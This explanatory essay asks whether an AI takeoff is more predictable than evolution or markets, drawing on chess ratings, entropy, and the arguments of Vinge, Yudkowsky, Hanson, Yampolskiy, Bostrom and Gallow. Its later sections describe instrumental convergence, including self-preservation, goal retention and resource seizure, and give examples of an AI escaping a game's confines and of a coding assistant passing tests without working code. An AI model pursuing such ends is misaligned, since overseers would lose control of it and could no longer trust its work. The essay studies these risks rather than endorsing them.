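# Is an AI takeoff driven by a deliberate intelligence more predictable than evolution or economic growth?

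## What is being compared, and what "predictable" means

An AI takeoff is the transition, fast or slow, from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Some forecasters expect it to take days, others decades. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdoes people at every such activity will also design better machines than people can. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, quotes Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

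Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. They describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Part of this is already visible. They cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that its systems completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. But they think the productivity gains so far fall short of what an explosion would need.

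Forecasters disagree about whether anyone could predict where a takeoff driven by a deliberate intelligence would lead. Some think we could predict roughly where things will end up if we knew the goals of the agent doing the improving. Others answer that we cannot foresee what a mind smarter than ours will do, whereas evolution and markets at least have trends we can extrapolate.

### Blind and steered processes

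Evolution, human planning and a takeoff are all examples of an optimization process, meaning any process that reliably produces results which would be very improbable by chance. The essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a car. Jumble the parts at random and you will almost certainly not get anything that travels, not even a cart. The arrangements that work are a tiny target in an enormous space, and human designers hit it. Natural selection hits targets of the same sort when it produces a cat. (The essay treats the term as an approximation, since neither evolution nor people have consistent preferences.)

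Natural selection is a blind process because nothing in it represents where it is heading. Variants arise, some leave more copies than others, and the next generation starts from whatever survived. In a steered process, an agent represents a goal and corrects course towards it. In Vinge's account, the world acts as its own simulator under natural selection, so each trial takes real lives and generations, while people can run their "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.

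A process can still be predictable when no agent is steering it. Anyone can predict that bread in a damp cupboard will go mouldy, even though no agent is aiming for mould. An agent's steering also doesn't make a process easy to predict if the forecaster has no idea what the agent wants.

The economy falls somewhere between evolution and a deliberately steered process. Firms plan factories, households plan budgets, and both change course when things go wrong. Governments and central banks try to influence the economy as a whole, but nobody steers it, and it results from many plans that partly conflict. A takeoff driven by a single AI system with a single goal would be a steered process, but one driven by many competing companies and their AI systems would be more like an economy with unusually intelligent participants. So anyone who argues from "the agent's goal" is assuming that there is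 one agent, or at least one goal.

### Three schools

Much of the older literature uses the term "the singularity", roughly the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence. People came to use the term for quite different theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), sorted these theses into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

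The core claim of Accelerating Change is that technology speeds up its own development, but people wrongly expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster can say with fair precision when AI will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives his trend-based date for the singularity as around 2045.

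The Event Horizon school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all our social and technological progress. It argues that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. In its strong form, the school holds that the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as capable as a superhuman intelligence could predict its actions, just as only a chess player of Deep Blue's strength could predict that computer's moves. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Vinge, who in 1993 wrote of science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future".

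The black-hole image has since changed meaning. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces it to a 1983 essay by Vinge and quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In that quote, the horizon means a point of no return. A person could accept that the process can't be reversed and still forecast the rest of it in detail.

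The third school, Intelligence Explosion, has Good and Yudkowsky himself among its advocates. They argue that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, the chain dies out after about ten improvements in total, but if it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117. This arithmetic doesn't determine how long a round takes, so the MIRI post adds the claim that progress will run on the timescale of transistors instead of neurons.

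The three schools disagree about how much of the future anyone can know. Yudkowsky thinks that their core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. If someone describes 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, they contradict both Event Horizon, which rules out such predictions, and Intelligence Explosion, which implies that the old rate will no longer hold. Yudkowsky does not spell out the conflict between Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion, but if nothing after smarter-than-human minds is predictable, then neither is a rapid climb to superintelligence.

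*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* argues that feedback from AI should break the historical curves, even though technology has built on itself for centuries, because until now the optimizer has hardly changed. Genes don't redesign natural selection, with rare exceptions such as sex, and scientists don't redesign the brain. Products accumulate at an accelerating rate, but the optimizer that makes them works at a roughly constant rate. If an AI rewrites its own design, that rate is no longer constant. This is a decent reason to distrust an extrapolated curve, but it doesn't supply a replacement, and the essay says such analogies are good for qualitative predictions at best.

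Individual thinkers also don't fit neatly into these schools. Vinge argued for the opaque wall, yet he used the steady trend in computer hardware to estimate when we would reach it, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought prediction failed only beyond the wall, and he softened even that claim under questioning. By September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found the milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable" hard to object to (Hanson 1998, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*).

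### Steps, pace and outcome

Part of the disagreement comes from using "predict" for three different things, which are the steps of a process, its pace and its outcome. When a plumber comes to fix a dripping tap, a householder who knows nothing about plumbing can be nearly sure that the drip will stop, but has only a vague idea whether the repair will take twenty minutes or the whole afternoon, and no idea which fitting the plumber will loosen first.

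In a takeoff, the steps are the particular inventions and actions, the pace is how fast they come, and the outcome is the resulting state of the world. Accelerating Change is mostly a thesis about pace. Intelligence Explosion predicts a much faster pace and a rough outcome (superintelligence), but includes very little about the steps. The Deep Blue argument for Event Horizon concerns only the steps. If it works, it shows that a weaker player cannot predict a stronger player's next move. Concluding that the whole future is unpredictable requires another premise, because the weaker player might well be able to predict who will win. Yudkowsky later used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this combination of less certainty about a smarter agent's actions and more certainty about their result.

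### Calibration and bits

To compare a takeoff with evolution or the economy, we need a common measure of predictability. A process is predictable to the extent that a calibrated forecaster can assign high probability to a narrow range of outcomes.

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. A single forecast can't show whether someone is calibrated. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, but that doesn't show he was poorly calibrated, because events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance fail to happen about 40% of the time.

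Calibration is also cheap. Anyone who gives each face of a fair die one chance in six is perfectly calibrated and no help to a gambler. What is missing is concentration, and entropy measures it. If the possible results have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the results. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair die has log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits, so it is harder to predict. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits. Zero bits means that the forecaster is certain. An overconfident forecaster can of course reach a low number by fooling herself, which is why the definition asks for calibration first.

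Entropy depends on what is being predicted. The exact result of a die roll has about 2.6 bits of entropy, but whether it is odd or even has only 1. For ten dice, the exact sequence has about 26 bits and the total has about 4.5, because many sequences lead to the same total. The total is easier to predict even though no agent is steering the dice. In any process, a coarse result is never harder to predict than the full list of steps that determines it. It would therefore be unfair to compare a vague forecast about superintelligence ("it will have a lot of resources") with a precise one about evolution ("this lineage will grow a fifth toe") and attribute the difference in predictability to intelligence.

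Predictability also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Uncertainty often grows with time, as when the entropy of the number of heads rises from 1 bit for one coin toss to about 4.4 bits for a hundred. But it can also shrink. Halfway through a plumber's visit, the kitchen could be in almost any state, but by evening the tap very probably works. Forecasters who reason from an agent's goals rely on uncertainty shrinking in this way, while those who extend a trend are usually safest over short periods.

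Predictability also depends on who is forecasting. A dealer who has peeked at the top card of a shuffled deck has no uncertainty about it, while a player who hasn't seen it has 5.7 bits. Information about the present pace of AI progress is also unevenly shared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence that Anthropic showed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its main finding, quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), is that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

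Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers an extreme case of the gap between insiders and outsiders. He imagines a society of software agents in which each generation builds a more intelligent one. These agents would have good reasons to compress their information, and maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. An orderly and purposeful society might therefore look more and more like noise from the outside, although humans could for a time still monitor some coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties. Hutter offers this only as a possibility, but it illustrates how a process can be thoroughly deliberate and still have very high entropy for the people watching it.

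No takeoff has yet run its course, so under any definition of "predictable", nobody has a track record of forecasting takeoffs or can show that they are calibrated about them. A forecaster's credibility has to come from somewhere else.

### The 1998 exchange

Hanson pressed this point in 1998. He had invited comments on Vinge's singularity concept, and an open debate followed that September on the Extropians mailing list (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Yudkowsky argued there that a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own code, could pass a point after which each gain in intelligence would make the next possible. He added that nobody could draw conclusions about it from human brains. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Hanson asked where the conclusions did come from, "if not by analogy with other intelligence growth processes?"

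Hanson drew fairly discouraging lessons from past growth. People try the easy big improvements first, so the later ones are harder even for smarter people. Growth is social, in that the whole world economy improves together rather than any single creature improving itself. Big easy wins are rare, so most growth comes from accumulating small ones.

Yudkowsky (1998), replying the same day, said that he was reasoning from his own design for such a system. He described evolution optimizing humans as "A" being optimized by "B", and a seed AI as "C" being optimized by "C", which has no precedent in nature. He expected "breakthroughs and bottlenecks" where Hanson expected a smooth accumulation. Yet he also supported this with analogies to the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons and the history of AI research. Hanson (1998) noticed this and, writing again on 17 September, asked which growth processes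 Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, listing ten candidates that included the biosphere, the world economy, the growth of cities and computer hardware. Yudkowsky (1998) accepted none of them in his answer that day, saying that his theory had "advanced enough to disprove, but not to prove."

Both positions have problems. If Yudkowsky is right that self-improvement has a structure without precedent, past growth rates are a much weaker guide to a takeoff, but a theory that can only rule outcomes out leaves probability spread over all the outcomes that remain. Hanson's forecasts are based on data, but his ten processes run at very different speeds, and choosing the right one requires a theory of what they have in common with a takeoff, which is what he was asking Yudkowsky for. The two men returned to the dispute at much greater length in 2008.

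Yudkowsky had written that when he visualized his system, he saw ways for an intelligent compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, to shrink it to a tenth of its size. In a later message, on 25 September, Hanson (1998) replied that any argument for a particular rate of change has to include time somewhere. The smaller program is an outcome, and we can't predict from the design alone whether the AI would take an afternoon or ten years to achieve it.

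## Predicting the outcome without predicting the steps

The main argument for calling a steered process more predictable is that a forecaster who knows what an agent wants, and trusts it to succeed, can predict the outcome without predicting the steps. Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, now on the site Read the Sequences, using the examples of a chess game and a lift to the airport.

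### Kasparov and the airport

Yudkowsky can't predict what Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will play next. He can only look for a good move with his own modest skill, and he would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes his prediction of how the game will end, but not of any single move. He expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov, though he can't say which. A draw or a loss would count against his belief. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a win.

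In the other example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He has no idea which way the car will go at each junction, but he was confident before he got in that it would end up at the airport. He would have been just as confident if the friend lived across town and took entirely different roads.

We usually predict things by starting from the present and working forward, as astronomers do with the planets. Sometimes a formula lets us skip the steps. If a coin shows heads and someone turns it over once a minute, it will show heads again after a hundred minutes, and the same formula works for minute 37. By contrast, a passenger who knows his friend's goal can predict where the journey ends but almost nothing about the middle, and he doesn't even need to know where it starts.

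The passenger does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to drive across it. He can be sure of all this without knowing any street names.

Yudkowsky thinks we are in a similar position with natural selection, since we can't predict the exact form of the next organism either. But with natural selection, a forecaster has to base her confidence on past regularities or on which traits the environment favors, while with a deliberate agent she can also use the agent's goal.

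### RandomBlue

Yudkowsky expects Kasparov to win without knowing which moves he will make, which is an example of Vingean uncertainty. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, uses a thought experiment to show that a forecaster can't derive her belief about the result from her beliefs about the actions alone.

Suppose you are playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move it could make. You don't have to be good at this to be calibrated. If there are 20 legal moves, you can give each one 5%, just as you would give each face of a die one chance in six. Now suppose you play instead against RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random using the probabilities you wrote down. If you gave a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. You have the same expectations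 about either opponent's next move, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and think you have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

You also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which opponent plays it. When Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, its search has rated that move above every alternative, including the one you thought best. The move is probably better than you realised, so you expect to lose sooner. When RandomBlue plays an unlikely move, the random draw has probably landed on a bad one, so you expect to win sooner.

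Suppose your opponent has to get through ten positions. In each, two moves look equally good to you, but one keeps the win and the other loses it. You give each move a 50% probability, so you have 10 bits of uncertainty about the sequence. RandomBlue, choosing at random, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding all ten good moves. You know that Deep Blue can calculate which move is good, so you are almost certain that it will win. You can't predict its moves only because you don't know which ones are good.

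A forecaster who could compute all the consequences could not be in this position. She would see which of the two moves was good and give it 100%. RandomBlue, drawing from her probabilities, would then play exactly like Deep Blue, and she would expect the same result from both. The point holds for any game. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it, so

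P(win) = Σ (over all won games) Π P(move | earlier moves)

If two opponents have the same move probabilities in every position, adding up the probabilities of all the games each could win gives them the same chance of winning. You can consistently expect different results only because no human could add up so many games.

Logical omniscience is the ability to see every consequence of what one believes. Standard probability theory assumes it, but people lack it. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, cites stupid chess moves as part of the evidence. People can therefore be uncertain about the result of a computation. *Logical Uncertainty*, on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. The answer is mathematically fixed, but for us the probability is about 0.5. Deep Blue's next move is uncertain to you in much the same way, even if you have a full listing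 of its program.

To predict that Deep Blue will win, you need to know that it selects its moves for winning and is good at it. Knowing that its moves are hard to predict isn't enough, because someone who picks moves at random is even harder to predict, and you can be confident that you will beat them.

### Bits per move and bits per game

Chess ratings let us measure the difference between predicting moves and predicting results. In the Elo system, a player with a lead of d rating points has an expected score of

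E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, put the range of human ratings at roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. If we ignore draws and treat the expected score as a probability of winning, we can work out how many bits of uncertainty about the winner remain.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Uncertainty about the winner |
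|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

Monroe and colleagues use 20 as a conservative estimate of the average number of legal moves. Guessing evenly among 20 moves leaves 4.3 bits of uncertainty per move, or about 173 bits over one player's 40 moves. When one player leads by 800 rating points, the uncertainty about who will win is 0.08 bits.

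This comparison makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. A contest with two possible results can never have more than 1 bit of uncertainty, so most of the drop from 4.3 bits to 0.08 comes from asking a question with fewer possible answers. Knowing the players' strengths accounts only for the drop from 1 bit to 0.08. That is still a large reduction, and a forecaster can achieve it without knowing how the pieces move.

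She does need the ratings, though, and ratings come from the results of many past games. There is no such record for superintelligent AI, so anyone forecasting a takeoff has to guess the size of the lead, which matters a lot. *Chess and Informatics* gives the score of the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov as 3.5–2.5. Taken at face value, that corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, which leaves 0.98 bits of uncertainty about a single game. Six games are far too few for a reliable rating, but with a lead that small, predicting that Deep Blue would beat the world champion was close to a coin toss, even though the same prediction would have been safe against an amateur.

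Our uncertainty about moves is also less than 4.3 bits, because we don't have to treat every move as equally likely. In 2020, researchers introduced Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the move a human at a given rating will play, which is often not the best move. Monroe and colleagues compared it with newer systems on 884,049 positions from online blitz games. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which models can easily memorise, and the rushed moves made after a player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves and Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. Allie, a larger model that also searches ahead, reached 55.9%, and their own Maia-3 reached 57.1%. *Amadeus* (September 2026), which builds on Maia-3, still cites that figure.

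If a forecaster gives the move she thinks most likely a 57% chance and spreads the rest evenly over 19 others, she has about 2.8 bits of uncertainty left. Some of that uncertainty may be impossible to remove. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that this kind of accuracy score misses the natural variability in human decisions. If a player would choose each of two moves half the time, even a perfect forecaster will name the right one only half the time.

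### Does predicting a choice require equal intelligence?

Vinge came to his view through writing fiction. He once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (Arbital quotes Vinge's account.) A story about a superhuman mind has to show what that mind does, so the author has to invent steps that he isn't intelligent enough to work out. A forecaster who only wants to predict the outcome may not need to work out those steps.

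As with Deep Blue, anyone who could always predict the computer's moves could play as well as it does by making them. Arbital's entry on *Vinge's Principle* limits this argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a person who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly and can predict that the best possible opponent will draw. But another Arbital entry, *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that this prediction holds only while the opponent stays within the game. If the computer managed to get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch you, the domain would no longer be simple.

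A reader of *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and so predict every move. This is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle therefore only covers predictions that people make in time to use them, and without a machine as powerful as the one they are predicting.

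The chess data also show that playing well and predicting well are different skills. Monroe and colleagues describe modern engines as decisively superhuman, yet their play often differs a good deal from people's. The move an engine picks is therefore a poor guide to what a club player will do, and more generally, being more intelligent than someone doesn't make their choices easy to predict.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) provides some evidence on whether a forecaster needs to calculate as well as the player does. Maia-3, which doesn't search ahead, predicted between 59.8% and 62.9% of moves in every rating band from 2500 to above 3000, so its accuracy didn't fall much as the players got stronger. Carlson then used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gave the highest probabilities in each position, and trained a small model to adjust those probabilities using the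 evaluations. This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% in blitz games by players above 3000, but hardly changed it for players below 2800.

To check that the improvement came from the search and not the extra training data, Carlson trained two versions of the model on the same games and gave only one of them the engine's evaluations. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by about half a percent, measured by the penalty for giving a low probability to the move the player chose. The version with them improved by about 10% at ratings above 3000. The evaluations helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed tactically and the player had avoided it. When Carlson repeated the experiment in Go, search improved predictions of professionals' moves but not amateurs'.

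These results fit Vinge's intuition fairly well, because a forecaster who can't calculate misses the moves that strong players find by calculating. But her success rate is still around 60%, which is far from "unknowable". The evidence is limited, since the top band contained only 105 players, all human and all weaker than Stockfish, and no one in these experiments was predicting a mind far beyond their own.

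### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to turn Vinge's argument into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
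2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in line 1 is false.

Line 1 has to refer to all the decisions, because a beginner may correctly predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being a grandmaster herself. So the proof can only rule out complete prediction. Yampolskiy accepts this and says his result leaves room for statistical predictions that are better than random.

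Line 2 requires the prediction to come early enough for the person to act on it. Someone who needs six years to work out one second of Deep Blue's search will know the move too late to play it.

Line 3 is the weakest. Suppose a woman runs a second copy of Deep Blue on a machine in the next room and reads its moves from the screen. She predicts every move and could play every one of them, but few people would say she had become as smart as the machine. If we count the machine as part of the predictor, then the predictor is as smart as Deep Blue, but it is no longer just a person, so line 4 doesn't apply. There is no contradiction in either case. This leaves roughly Arbital's version of the claim, that people can't predict the exact moves "without machine aid".

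The proof also doesn't carry over to outcomes. If we replace "decisions" with "results", line 2 would become the claim that anyone who can predict a result can bring it about. But a spectator who predicts that Kasparov will win can't beat Mr. G herself, and the passenger who knows he will reach the airport couldn't have driven there. Yampolskiy himself writes that we can typically predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing the intermediate steps. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that a world run by superintelligences would settle into one of a fairly small number of "attractors", each arranged to contain as much as possible of whatever its rulers value.

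Yampolskiy has a better point about side effects. Many different paths lead to any given goal, he writes, and most of them are undesirable or unsafe. *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the eleventh century who saw a sketch of one wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they don't know the physics that makes it work. If they were told that the builder wanted a cool house and was very good at getting what he wanted, they could predict the cool house but not the noise or the power station. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport can be sure of catching his flight without knowing whether the friend will run a red light. A forecast based on an agent's goal covers only what the goal is about. To predict anything else, we may need to know the steps.

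Yampolskiy also suggests, as a heuristic, that our surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between us and the agent. This is too simple even for predicting actions. *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI less competent than a human could still be unpredictable if it searched among options that people rarely consider.

### Popper and Deutsch on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made an argument that does count against predicting outcomes. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, that we can't scientifically predict how our knowledge will grow, and that we therefore can't predict the course of history. We can't predict the growth of knowledge, he reasoned, because if we could say today what we will first discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. This resembles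 Vinge's argument, but it applies to our own future discoveries, so it doesn't require one mind to be smarter than another.

The physicist David Deutsch took up the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from "prophecy", the claim to know things that depend on knowledge nobody has created yet. A takeoff would consist largely of new knowledge, so most detailed forecasts of one would count as prophecy. Followers of Deutsch can also fairly object to the chess examples. The rules and the conditions for winning are fixed in advance, and it is doubtful whether a program creates new knowledge by searching through possible moves.

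The argument clearly applies to steps, since the content of a discovery is a step. It also applies to some outcomes, because whether an agent can reach its goal may depend on facts that nobody has discovered. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Their goal was well known and didn't change, and some of them were very clever. A forecaster in 1500 who reasoned from their goal and ability might have been confident that they would eventually succeed. She would have been wrong, because chemical reactions can't turn one element into another, which nobody knew yet.

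Present knowledge can also make us more confident. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital discussion that uses the same example to argue that we now understand chemistry well enough to say that even an arbitrarily smart agent won't turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Such knowledge lets us rule out some outcomes, but not predict which of the others will happen.

Popper said that his conclusion applied only to developments that the growth of knowledge might influence, and that social scientists could still predict what would happen under given conditions. His argument also has less force when many different discoveries would lead to the same outcome. The friend can still get to the airport if one road is closed, and a company that wants cheaper batteries can try hundreds of materials. Knowing the goal is much less useful for prediction when the outcome depends on one particular discovery.

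Popper's argument is also a problem for people who extrapolate trends. Economic growth depends on new knowledge too, so anyone who extends a growth curve fifty years into the future is assuming discoveries that nobody has made yet.

### Four premises

The arguments of Vinge and Yampolskiy concern steps, and they leave the airport example standing. But that example contains several assumptions that are easy to overlook because they are so often true of friends with cars. To predict an outcome from an agent's goal, a forecaster needs four premises:

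1. **She knows the goal.** The passenger knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight. A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's final goal may still appeal to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, but this supports a vaguer forecast.
2. **The goal stays fixed.** The friend doesn't decide halfway that he would rather go to the beach.
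3. **The agent is competent enough for the obstacles.** The friend can drive and knows the city, and there is a usable road to the airport. The alchemists failed here. Some obstacles may also defeat any agent, such as chaotic systems, in which tiny differences soon grow into large ones.
4. **No comparable agent opposes it.** Nobody with a car as fast is trying to keep the passenger away from the airport. Kasparov's win is nearly certain against an amateur and very uncertain against Deep Blue.

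Chess makes the first two premises look easier to meet than they are, because both players want to win throughout the game and everyone knows it. Elo ratings therefore provide evidence only about the third and fourth premises, and the 0.08 bits in the table applies only if the first two hold.

The doubts also add up. If a forecaster is 90% sure of each premise, and her doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%. The outcome might still happen if one of them fails, but she would have lost her reason for expecting it. A 66% chance leaves 0.93 bits of uncertainty, nearly as much as a coin toss. She would have to be about 99.75% sure of each premise to reduce that to 0.08 bits, the uncertainty in a chess game where one player is rated 800 points higher.

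## Whether the agent's goals can be known and stay fixed

The passenger on the way to the airport knows his friend's goal because the friend has told him, and because he knows what people are usually doing when they offer someone a lift. A forecaster has no such experience with superintelligent AI. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that the forecaster can't infer the agent's goal from its intelligence either. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

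The thesis has small exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals are likely, so a forecaster may still be able to learn an agent's goal in some other way.

### Three ways to predict a motive

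Bostrom suggests three ways, which he calls design competence, inheritance and convergent instrumental reasons.

If an agent's designers can give it the goal they chose and make it keep that goal, anyone who knows what the designers want also knows what the agent will want, perhaps before it exists. A forecaster would then know the agent's goal, which is what the airport argument requires. But developers of current AI systems don't write a goal into a program. They reward a model for some measurable behaviour and hope it learns what they intended. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the model's average behaviour may differ from what the training rewarded, and that the training may have rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. For example, a company that rewards a coding assistant for passing tests may get one that passes them with code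 that doesn't do what the company wanted.

A digital mind copied from a human brain in enough detail to run as a program might inherit the original person's motives, and might keep some of them after upgrades had made it superintelligent. A forecaster could then predict its behavior from what she knows about people, or about that particular person. This only works if the copy is accurate and the motives survive the upgrades, and Bostrom advises caution on both points. Language models learn from human writing, which is very different from copying a brain, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to them.

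Predicting from convergent reasons requires almost no knowledge of the agent's final goal, because almost any agent would have reason to pursue certain means, a pattern called instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists five of these means: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. The agent has to be intelligent enough to see that they would help it, so Bostrom thinks this kind of prediction becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, whereas Vinge expected greater intelligence to make prediction harder.

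### Knowing the means but not the end

A forecaster who relies on instrumental convergence expects the agent to gather energy, materials and computing power, but doesn't know what it will do with them. An agent that wants to calculate pi and one that wants to make paperclips might look much the same for years and still produce very different worlds.

She doesn't learn the individual steps either. Bostrom says that convergent reasons don't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because a superintelligence could find clever and counterintuitive ways of getting what it needs, perhaps using undiscovered physics. She can still predict that it will pursue the convergent means somehow.

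For some purposes that is enough. If the question is whether people will still control the Earth's resources, it may not matter much whether the agent took them to compute pi or to make paperclips. Convergence is important in arguments about catastrophe because, if it holds, it would let us forecast the outcome people care about most from very little information.

An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) claims only that convergence makes superintelligent AI "slightly more predictable". It compares the convergent means to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, is useful in nearly every environment, so separate lineages have evolved it many times. If the comparison is right, forecasters can sometimes predict useful means in a blind process too, and convergence gives steered processes less of an advantage in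 predictability than it first seems to.

Convergence also depends on the agent's situation. Bostrom expects unlimited resource acquisition mainly from a singleton, a single decision-making agency with no serious rivals. An agent that arrives after others have claimed the resources may have nothing left to acquire. Bostrom also says we don't fully understand how competition between superintelligences would change their reasons for acting.

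### An agent with random desires

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests convergence with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that she has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. (He thinks one could reasonably question both. Training an AI for a task might well make it more likely to want to do that task.)

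To make "random" precise, he gives every possible world, meaning every complete way things could turn out, a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. We don't know the numbers, but our uncertainty about them meets three conditions:

1. We expect the same number, on average, for every world.
2. Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it.
3. Learning the number for one world tells us nothing about the number for another.

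Gallow then asks whether Sia, choosing rationally from n options, has more than a 1 in n chance of choosing a particular one. This is a low bar, since with ten options an 11% chance would pass.

He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, he says, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failing. So even if resources would be useful to almost any agent, it doesn't follow that almost any agent will pursue them.

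When Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. When she has more than two, each has a real chance of being chosen, provided she can care about which option she takes as well as its outcome. That chance is at least 25% for each of three options and at least 12.5% for each of four. But the chances needn't be equal, and Gallow finds three tendencies in her choices.

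Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance. The value of an option to her is the average of the numbers for the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Averages of many numbers are rarely extreme, just as the average of ten dice is rarely close to 6. An option with a certain result depends on a single number, so its value is more often extremely high or extremely low, and it is more often the best option available (and more often the worst). To get this result, Gallow also assumes that the numbers follow the same bell curve for every world. The spread of an option's value is then proportional to

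√(Σ p²)

where the sum runs over the probabilities p that Sia gives to the possible results. This is 1 for a certain result and 0.5 for four equally likely results. Suppose Sia can choose between one option with a certain result and two options with four equally likely results each. She will choose the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time. That reduces a forecaster's uncertainty about the choice from 1.585 bits to 1.572, which is hardly worth having.

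This tendency favours choices whose results are predictable to Sia, but not necessarily to humans, because the probabilities in the formula are hers. She could be certain of an option's result even if no human could foresee where it would lead.

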